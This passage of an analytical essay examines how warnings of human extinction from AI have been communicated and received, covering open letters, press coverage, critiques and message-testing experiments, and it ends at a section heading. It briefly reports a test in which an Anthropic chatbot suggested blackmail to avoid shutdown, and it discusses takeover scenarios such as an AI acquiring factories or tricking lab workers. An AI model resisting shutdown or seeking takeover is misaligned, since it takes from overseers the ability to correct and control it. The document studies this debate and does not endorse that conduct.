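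FLI staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first saw it when they were asked to sign. To find out what people had meant by signing, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023, *Why They're Worried*). Most respondents did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears, and almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute, signed although he thought both the request and the reasons were wrong.

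They signed anyway to draw attention to various concerns. Vardi was worried about political division and better phishing emails. The machine learning researcher Phillip Isola worried most about countries turning AI models into weapons. The roboticist Benjamin Rosman mentioned criminals who clone a person's voice to fake a kidnapping. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious. Only a few, such as the software researcher James Koppel, put existential risk first, and Koppel said the aim was to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground".

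The paper is unreviewed coursework based on a small group of people who chose to reply, so it can't establish what share of all signatories feared extinction. It does show that a signature is poor evidence of a person's p(doom). Struckman and Kupiec complain that the press discussed a few famous names and treated everyone else as one group of supporters. FLI said openly that its signatories did not all agree with it "a hundred percent", but people who saw only the number of signatures would not have known that.

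### The Time article and the White House briefing

On 29 March 2023, as newspapers reported the letter, Time published a much blunter warning. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) said he respected the people who had signed the letter but had not signed it himself because it was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and to accept some risk of nuclear war, if necessary.

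He justified all this by arguing that engineers in most fields learn from their failures, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure with superintelligence, so the first attempt would have to work. He also wrote in the TIME article that if AI had to meet the standards for a bridge that carries a couple of thousand cars, the whole field "would be shut down tomorrow". Business Insider summarised the article by quoting its phrase "shut it all down".

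The next day, according to the White House transcript, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked at a briefing whether the government would regulate AI, as the signatories of the pause letter wanted. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, gave a serious answer about the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a "comprehensive process". Doocy then said that an expert from MIRI was predicting that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?"

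People laughed, including Jean-Pierre, who remarked on Doocy's delivery. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre repeated that there was a comprehensive process. Doocy asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware, and she said the administration took the matter very seriously. The exchange ended with Jean-Pierre thanking Doocy "for the drama". The transcript marks laughter several times.

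Six words of Yudkowsky's article had reached the White House, without the reasoning behind them. Doocy's question about self-awareness then brought in consciousness, which Yudkowsky's argument does not require. Mediaite's *Fox's Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling About Slaughter* added a "robot apocalypse". The Independent's headline on a report by Asher (2023) was about the laugh, and began *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means*. Krueger opened his New Scientist article with the exchange, which he took as a sign of how readily people dismiss the danger.

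The laughter is weaker evidence of dismissal than it looks. It began after a deadpan understatement, and Jean-Pierre had answered the question about the letter seriously a minute earlier. The reporters may have been laughing at Doocy's joke, at the idea of extinction, or out of discomfort. Viewers could not tell which, and like the people in the smoky waiting room, they may have looked at others' faces to judge whether to worry.

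### One sentence

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, tried to make the subject respectable with a 22-word statement. *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A preamble explained that severe risks can be difficult to voice, and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion" and create common knowledge of how many experts took these risks seriously. Researchers have less reason to worry about seeming alarmist if they can see hundreds of eminent signatories and know that their colleagues have seen them too.

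The signatories included Hinton and Bengio, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and a member of the US Congress. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. Leaders from Meta did not sign.

So many people could agree because the sentence contains no mechanism, date, probability or policy. A signatory might put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 90%. Altman could sign it while continuing to build more powerful systems, and so could someone who wanted him to stop. The statement showed that they all thought the risk deserved attention, but it did not address their main disagreements.

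The statement was short and hard to misquote, and both Roose and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) printed it in full. But the headline of Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) exaggerated it by announcing a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Signatories had compared the priority that the two risks deserve, not their size. A person could think extinction from AI is much less likely than nuclear war and still want to give it equal priority because nobody would survive it.

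Some journalists added emotion that the dry, 22-word statement lacked. ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority* described the biggest creators of AI as "screaming in unison". Roose, by contrast, wrote that the technology "might one day" pose an existential threat. Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) noted that experts had come together "again", which suggests that such statements could quickly become routine.

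Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". In the press release he also discussed malicious use and misinformation, and the Center called it crucial to address the harm AI already does. The sentence that people signed did not include these concerns, and critics soon accused the signatories of distracting the public from existing harm.

FLI combined the short form with a demand for action in its Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025 (FLI's list of letters dates it to September). In 30 words, signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and "strong public buy-in". FLI's list showed 134,015 signatures in August 2026, more than four times as many as the pause letter had.

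| Document | Length | Extinction named in the text people signed? | Action requested | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words | No | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | 22 words | Yes | None specified | More than 350 at launch |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 30 words | No | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions are met | 134,015 |

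The totals are not directly comparable, because the Center for AI Safety wanted a list of notable people and checked each one by email or personal contact, while FLI invited the public to sign. The larger numbers also came after AI had become part of everyday life, so brevity alone can't explain them. Brevity again hid disagreement, because the 2025 statement does not define a scientific consensus or name anyone to judge when it exists. People can therefore sign it whether they expect that consensus in five years or never.

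### Films and sponsored videos

For about a decade, wealthy donors concerned about AI had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on persuading elite institutions. By 2026 some campaigners wanted to reach the general public. In March the Oscar-winning filmmaker Daniel Roher released a documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. A film can explain the reasons that a one-sentence statement leaves out. The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April, but the film had a mixed reception. Roher said in a story carried by Hindustan Times that he "had anticipated the film to have a bigger impact".

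Other groups paid people who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the 2025 and 2026 videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had received just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million views, and an episode that ControlAI sponsored of SciShow, a popular science programme hosted by Hank Green, received 1.8 million. FLI had funded 30 projects to make such material and planned to spend $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley trained creators who had covered subjects such as romance novels and climate change, and required 60% of their output during the fellowship to be about AI's effects on society.

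The 1.8 million views do not show how many people believed the message or watched to the end, and some viewers presumably watch everything SciShow makes. Sponsorship also makes it harder to tell whether speakers believe what they are saying. Green said openly that he wanted to show his viewers a range of opinions and that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Someone who saw only the sponsored episode might still assume that he shared ControlAI's fears.

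Competition for viewers also affects the wording. ControlAI's collaborations have had titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down, but few people watched it. He then found a detail deep in Anthropic's paper that let him change "blackmail" to "murder" in the title, and the video reached 10 million views. He may not have misreported the paper, but he chose the word to attract viewers, and the title doesn't mention that the murder was part of a test.

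Researchers can use plain language without being sensational. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, found that technical terms meant nothing to people outside the field. He started telling strangers in bars, airports and taxis that he was an AI researcher and that "I think we might all die", and they usually wanted to hear more. Conversation has an advantage over video because the listener can ask why. Janet Oganah, one of the Berkeley fellows, mostly discusses AI through work and jobs. Her audience is about 70% women, many from the African diaspora, and she thinks they might not otherwise hear from AI safety researchers.

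In July 2026 employees published another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", whose title suggests a demand about speed rather than the pause FLI had asked for. By then warnings of extinction had appeared on millions of screens and attracted well over 100,000 signatures. Soares, whose own warnings included the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still thought few people outside the field had taken them in. "The message never broke containment until now," he said in September, after the resignation at Anthropic.

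## The charges against extinction talk: distraction, marketing and unfalsifiability

Many opponents of these warnings object to people giving them at all, whether or not the argument behind them is sound. They say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI already does, advertises the companies that build it, relies on claims that can't be tested, or repeats an old religious story. Only the complaint about testing bears directly on whether AI will cause human extinction.

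### Distraction

A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* was headlined "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise its two complaints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The first is that doomsday talk encourages nations to race to build AI, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what to regulate. Earlier that year, in May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had complained of "sci-fi" that is "dressed up as science".

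*The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a Noema magazine essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (three Montreal academics and a vice president of Google), makes the fullest case that extinction talk is a distraction. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and money goes to whatever society puts first, so making extinction a global priority takes lawmaking, research and money away from other problems. They also argue that rules written for superintelligence can make other problems harder to solve. For example, limiting the open release of AI models makes sense if the fear is a system that spreads beyond human control, but it may also make AI less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent.

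Richards and colleagues concede that extinction from AI is possible, though they call it unlikely. They also want some research on it to continue and think most people who warn of it are sincere. They compare the risk to that of an asteroid strike, which has happened before and could happen again, but on which society spends little because other problems are more pressing.

They also accuse the other side of a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If the importance of a danger is its probability times its harm, an infinite harm outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. But the case for taking extinction seriously doesn't depend on infinite harm. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 10% chance that everyone dies is an expected loss of 830 million lives, and a one in a billion chance is an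 expected loss of about eight. People who disagree about whether to make extinction a priority mostly disagree about the probability, which the comparison with Pascal doesn't help settle.

The philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly, a former and a current director at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, answered Nature within weeks in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023). They call it absurd to assume that we can't worry about two things at once. They argue that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that freezing weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the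 risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price and Connelly suggest a crude upper limit of 1 in 10 million, roughly the rate of serious accidents per commercial flight. They doubt that Nature's editors could have shown that the risk was that low.

This is a good reply to a headline that tells people to stop talking. It is less effective against Richards and colleagues, who deny only that extinction belongs among society's highest priorities, because a government cannot divide its budget using only a rule about which dangers we may ignore.

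Richards and colleagues also hope that work on present problems will reduce the distant danger. Teaching people to resist AI-generated scams, for example, might also help them resist a manipulative superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that someone still has to study the extreme scenarios to find out which present measures would help. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise want people to discuss both present problems and extreme risks.

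"Distraction" can mean that individuals who hear about extinction care less about discrimination or surveillance. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments and found no such effect. The word can also mean that institutions move money, experts and legislation from present harms to hypothetical ones, a claim that has not been comparably tested.

Swoboda and colleagues find the institutional claim largely unsupported. One of them works at FLI, the organisation behind the pause letter. They point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. They also cite a 2023 analysis in which Grunewald found that online searches about AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations had held steady or grown. These facts rule out a collapse of interest in present harms, but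 distraction could still have slowed its growth. For example, a budget for studying discrimination might grow by 10% in a year when it would otherwise have grown by 30%. To detect that, researchers would have to compare governments or funders that took up extinction with similar ones that did not.

### Whose voices set the terms

The Nature editorial's complaint about who dominates the discussion has better evidence behind it, some of it in a philosophical analysis by Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024). *Talking existential risk into being* applies the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication to warnings of extinction. According to Habermas, anyone who speaks in order to reach an understanding claims that what she says is true, that she means it, and that it is right by the norms of the situation. A listener may challenge any of these claims. A speaker who falls short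 on one of them may be acting strategically, trying to get her way by something other than a better argument. Westerstrand and colleagues conclude that the warnings of technology leaders fail on all three counts.

Their most useful evidence is about Britain. In September 2023 the government disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics without announcing it. Meanwhile it was building up a Frontier AI Task Force under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, who recruited people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several groups concerned with catastrophic risk. The same month Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement at the United Nations and called it an "expert consensus". In October, 122 organisations complained in an open letter that industry voices were dominating the debate.

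This looks very much like a government replacing one group of experts with another. It is a single case, and the government might have closed the ethics board anyway, but it shows how a politician can use a one-sentence statement. The signatories agreed on almost nothing beyond the sentence, and Richards and colleagues point out that leaders in AI ethics had not signed.

Westerstrand and colleagues are much less convincing on whether the warnings are true. They argue that intelligence depends on having a body and sharing a life with other people, so the idea of a superintelligent machine is confused. But the extinction argument needs only a system that plans and acts more effectively than people do, whether or not it counts as intelligent. They admit that they can't know whether the speakers are sincere, so they rely on circumstantial evidence, such as OpenAI's lobbying to weaken parts of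 the European Union's AI law while Sam Altman was voicing fears about AI. The charge that the warnings are marketing also rests on suspicions of this kind.

### Marketing

In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the communication professor Michael Serazio (2026) argues, without accusing anyone of lying, that warnings of extinction help to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends them to. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings at enormous valuations, and investors will want to know what could justify them. Serazio jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails, and suggests that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end humanity.

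The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for Prospect, arguing that the AI industry has imposed this story on everyone else. He thinks technology companies spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, until the men came to believe it. Journalists, he says, then assume that the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill us. Critics of AI can also exaggerate its power. The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it, and Umbau's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies the term to the spread of the 2023 pause letter through the press.

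Yudkowsky and Bostrom had no AI product to sell, so they would have had little reason to give the warnings if these were only advertising. Staff who resign are a better test, because they give up salaries and influence. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. The commentator Andrew Doyle mentions two others. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned in 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and said he would study poetry. Neither mentioned extinction in those remarks, but Jacob Coxon did in his resignation post that September, and he added that it was not a marketing stunt.

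People without an AI product can also benefit from fear of AI. In The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who backs AI start-ups, points out that fear brings speaking fees to individuals, donations to nonprofits and campaign contributions to legislators. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, attributes much of the debate to billionaires who gave hundreds of millions of dollars to organisations that study the risk. Ng also suspects some large companies of exaggerating the danger so that governments will require licences, which would hamper competitors that release their models freely. That would give a company a reason to frighten legislators even if the warnings put customers off.

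Sceptics have financial interests too. Ng invests in the industry, one of the Noema essay's writers works for Google, and Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs when he dismissed the more futuristic predictions. Disqualifying everyone with a financial interest would leave few experts on either side.

The resignations are good evidence that many warnings are sincere, which Serazio never denied. His claim is about the warnings' effect, so he would need to show that they increase investment or sales. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence of this. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the alarm. They also note that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Serazio's own study of more than seventy AI commercials gives another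 reason for doubt, because the ones he describes promise help with book clubs, children's fan letters and eulogies. Danger may impress investors more than customers, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Giving the odds and carrying on

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, has a different complaint, which assumes that the speakers are sincere. After Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, Newport objected in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that employees of an American company were describing their own work as a possible cause of human extinction and had no interest in stopping. Newport doesn't believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he judges the company's conduct by what its staff say they believe.

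He wants companies to stop increasing the power of agents that run for days without supervision, have hacking tools and face few limits on the commands they execute. This remedy is narrower than a general halt, and he thinks it would cost the companies almost no revenue because ordinary coding assistants don't work like those agents.

Others had noticed the same mismatch between words and conduct in 2023. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day after the Center for AI Safety's statement, argued that industry leaders who thought their current or next systems might kill everyone should immediately shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Richards and colleagues instead suspected that, since most AI researchers carry on working, at some level they regard extinction as remote.

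The frontier labs' behaviour doesn't show that they are insincere, because their usual defence, that less careful rivals would build superintelligence anyway, is enough to explain it. But that defence is a poor answer to Newport, because every competitor can make it, and people outside the companies bear the risk without having agreed to it.

The word "threatened" in Newport's title is unfair to Hubinger, who was stating a risk that he works to reduce. If people get angry at an employee for giving the odds, his colleagues have a reason to keep their own estimates private, and the public will know less about what the companies are doing.

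### Unfalsifiability and missing pathways

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that science requires falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Ng sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it would happen. He found that their answers amounted to "it could happen", which he can't disprove any more than he can disprove that our radio signals will lead aliens to wipe us out. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They expected the book to be full of evidence and found that it was not. All three work at the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world.

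The academic literature gives this charge some support. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two scholarly databases and examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little to support them, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. A considerable share of the papers tied loss of control to mental states such as consciousness, and one predicted that AI would develop motivations once it became aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues conclude that people can judge how plausible such futures are but cannot prove or disprove them.

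Their review left out blogs and books, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. It is therefore a fair criticism of the journals, but it doesn't test the best arguments for extinction risk, which don't depend on consciousness.

The claim in Yudkowsky and Soares' title is technically falsifiable, because it would be proved false if somebody built superintelligence and people survived. But if the claim is true, testing it would kill everyone, so Khlaaf can reasonably ask for predictions that we could check before anyone builds superintelligence.

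Critics also ask how AI would kill everyone. Khlaaf points out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, had to enter on a USB drive. Xing told CNN that instructions for chemical weapons are freely available online, yet such weapons are rare because laws and law enforcement control the supplies. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, argues that killing everyone would not be easy. These are serious obstacles, but Stuxnet did get in, and an AI that could trick or pay someone to carry a drive might get in the same way.

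Soares' answer is that we can't predict how a much more capable opponent will win. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to name the moves that will beat him. This shows that a forecast can be reasonable without a pathway. It is weak as a defence of the extinction forecast in particular, for three reasons:

- The beginner's confidence rests on a long record of games that grandmasters have won against weak players. Humanity has no record of contests with superintelligence.
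- A grandmaster starts with as many pieces as the beginner. With only a king left, he can't beat anyone. A new AI system has no laboratories or factories of its own, so the forecast assumes that it could acquire them. Soares does assume this, and told CNN that he fears an AI that can "start from almost nothing".
- The answer works against every detailed objection. If a sceptic shows that one route to extinction is closed, the believer can say that the AI would find another. That may be true, but it leaves the sceptic with no way to show that the forecast is wrong.

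Richards and colleagues make the more testable argument that a superintelligence would need people for as long as they mine its metals, run its power stations and build its chips. It would presumably protect us for that reason, just as we have reason to protect the plants that make our oxygen. Before it could do without us, someone would have to automate all of this work, and people could intervene at each major step. On this view, we can measure how close the danger is by tracking how much of the work has been automated.

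Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence, by definition, could plan and persuade better than any human. It might make money on financial markets or manipulate public opinion, so they doubt that people could rely on any checkpoint once it exists. Soares fears that if robots can build factories and more robots, humanity could "silently cross the point of no return".

Their disagreement therefore depends partly on whether people could recognize a dangerous system in time to stop it. Researchers can test today's systems for deception and resistance to shutdown. The results, whether positive or negative, should change a reasonable person's estimate of the risk at least slightly, but they would not settle the matter because a far more capable system might behave differently.

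The Challenger engineers could name the part that would fail and the weather that would cause it. Nobody can be this specific about superintelligence, which is a problem even for people who accept the danger. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, notes that even mildly different stories of an AI takeover call for substantially different research and policies. A government worried about an AI tricking a laboratory worker would tighten control over biological supplies, while one worried about self-replicating robots would inspect factories.

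### Religion

Like Khlaaf, some scholars have linked talk about AI to religion. Robert Geraci and Beth Singler, who study religion and technology, have written about its apocalyptic themes. An essay published on Just Tech, an online platform of the Social Science Research Council, compares today's "AI doomers" with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, most of them connected to Judaism, Christianity or Islam. It also cites a historian's definition of millennialism as belief in a coming transformation of society that will change everything. By that definition, people who expect AI to bring paradise are millennialists too. Newport describes the leaders of AI companies as would-be prophets whose machine god will either heal the world or destroy it.

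The likeness may help explain why the idea appeals to people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of why people treat AI as human, describes the psychologist Justin Barrett's theory of the origins of religion. Barrett argues that people are too quick to see intentions in the world around them, because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is much less dangerous than missing a real one. The same habit could lead someone to see a scheming mind in a computer program. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told CNN that there is "something very seductive" about making a computer spring to life, and that this can lead programmers to expect limitless progress.

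Explaining why people find a belief attractive doesn't show that it is false. Nuclear war resembles Armageddon, for example, but the threat from nuclear missiles is real. Barrett's theory also implies that false alarms are worth tolerating when a missed danger would be fatal, which is Price and Connelly's argument for taking extinction seriously.

The long list of failed predictions also does not show that the next one will fail, because if a prediction of total extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to read the list. The list does show how often people have believed that the end was near on very poor evidence, which is a good reason to ask those who predict extinction from AI for better evidence, as Khlaaf does.

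## Experiments on what extinction messages do to an audience

Some criticisms of extinction talk predict how it will affect listeners, so researchers can test them. They can randomly assign people to see a warning or not, then compare the two groups' answers. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar at the start, so the warning is the most likely cause of any clear difference afterwards. Few researchers have done this with warnings about AI. Others have asked people to choose between rival messages, or surveyed an audience before and after a talk.

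### Headlines about catastrophe and concern about present harms

The largest experiments tested the criticism that extinction talk distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They preregistered their hypotheses, recording what they would test before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking results afterwards.

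Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be similar across groups.

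In the first experiment, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this "capability" question mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be. In the second experiment they therefore asked separately, on scales from 1 to 10, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third experiment they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

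The table compares people who read the headlines about catastrophe with people who read none.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
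| AI's capability to cause present harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
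| Impact of present harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers conventionally treat a value under 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would be expected to pass that threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted values are higher to account for this.

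Reading five headlines in a row about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but only by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

Ratings of present harms mostly stayed level or rose. The exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. This fits the charge that extinction warnings distract people from present harms, but the difference narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the same rating was 0.11 points higher than in the control group, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points. The third experiment therefore makes a large distraction effect very unlikely, but a small one is still possible given the two experiments together.

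In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They also rated the impact of existential harm, if it happened, about the same as the impact of present harm. This is strange if they took existential harm to mean the end of humanity. It resembles the scope insensitivity that psychologists find when they ask people about saving different numbers of birds from drowning. The ten-point scale may also be partly to blame, since anyone who rates job losses an 8 can rate extinction only slightly higher.

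The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, takes its title from this comparison, which an ordinary opinion poll could have produced. In the release, Hoes describes the experimental result more carefully, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

"Automatically" is a sensible qualification, because the experiments added headlines about catastrophe without removing other news. Front-page space is limited, so an article about extinction may replace one about discrimination. Readers who never see the discrimination article could end up less concerned about discrimination than they would have been, even though the extinction article didn't change their minds about it. To test for this, researchers would have to study which articles editors leave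 out.

### Messages in competition

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

Each respondent answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four messages chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is

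score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also scored well, and the scores of the three messages on that topic varied least, so their exact wording seems to have mattered less. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had moderate scores, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

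The method forces people to choose, which prevents them from calling everything important. But it can't measure whether a message works, because every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero however persuasive the messages are. If a message about jobs would lead 45% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would lead 40% to do so, the extinction message could lose nearly every comparison and still be worth sending.

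Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate how uniform the result was. They write in their summary that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics". In the detailed results, it was the worst or second-worst of six themes for most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues' theory that people shut out reminders of death does not easily explain the moderate success of messages about weapons of mass destruction, since those weapons also kill people in enormous numbers. Their point about unfamiliar dangers explains it better, because most people have seen pictures of Hiroshima. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these psychological mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI.

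Three messages are also a small sample of the possible warnings about extinction, and a single message can change a theme's average a lot. In the mental health theme, the average was much lower because of one line about an AI that was "a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without that line, people chose the theme's messages as most and least compelling about equally often. A better or worse line about extinction might have changed the extinction theme's score in the same way, though probably not enough to put it at the top.

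Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a preregistered trial in March 2026, it had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that scores are relative to the highest-scoring harm. If so, extinction had about a seventh of the mobilising effect of environmental harm on this index, and its score doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

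More than a quarter of the participants went on to sign a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, because people often don't do what they say they will. But the overall figure doesn't show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often than the others.

Social Change Lab had explained its plans in a funding appeal on Manifund, *how to mobilize people on ai risk experimental message testing*. It asked for $52,750 to find out why the majorities who worry about AI so rarely join campaigns. Of that, $13,175 was for recruiting participants in Britain and the United States, and most of the rest was to pay a lead researcher, who would also interview campaigners and study earlier movements against nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The organisation's funders over the previous year included the Climate Emergency Fund, and its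 founder had worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion. A sceptic might therefore suspect bias in the finding that environmental harms came first. The preregistration offers some protection, and a preference for environmental causes wouldn't explain why extinction scored so much lower than job losses.

People can also be most concerned about one issue and most willing to act on another. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) mentions Social Change Lab research in which AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern, and infers that warfare is the issue most likely to prompt protests. The update doesn't identify the research, which may or may not be the same trial. Either way, the inference is doubtful, because environmental harms came first when Social Change Lab measured willingness to act.

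Jobs came first in the American test but well behind environmental harms in the British one. The American test had no environmental theme, which may fully explain the difference. Focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest another reason. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but tended to think it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the issue with politics.

Extinction warnings came last in both tests, which used different methods in different countries. Together, the tests are fairly good evidence that a brief warning about extinction is less effective at recruiting the general public than a brief warning about something closer to people's daily lives.

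### Changes of mind after a short text

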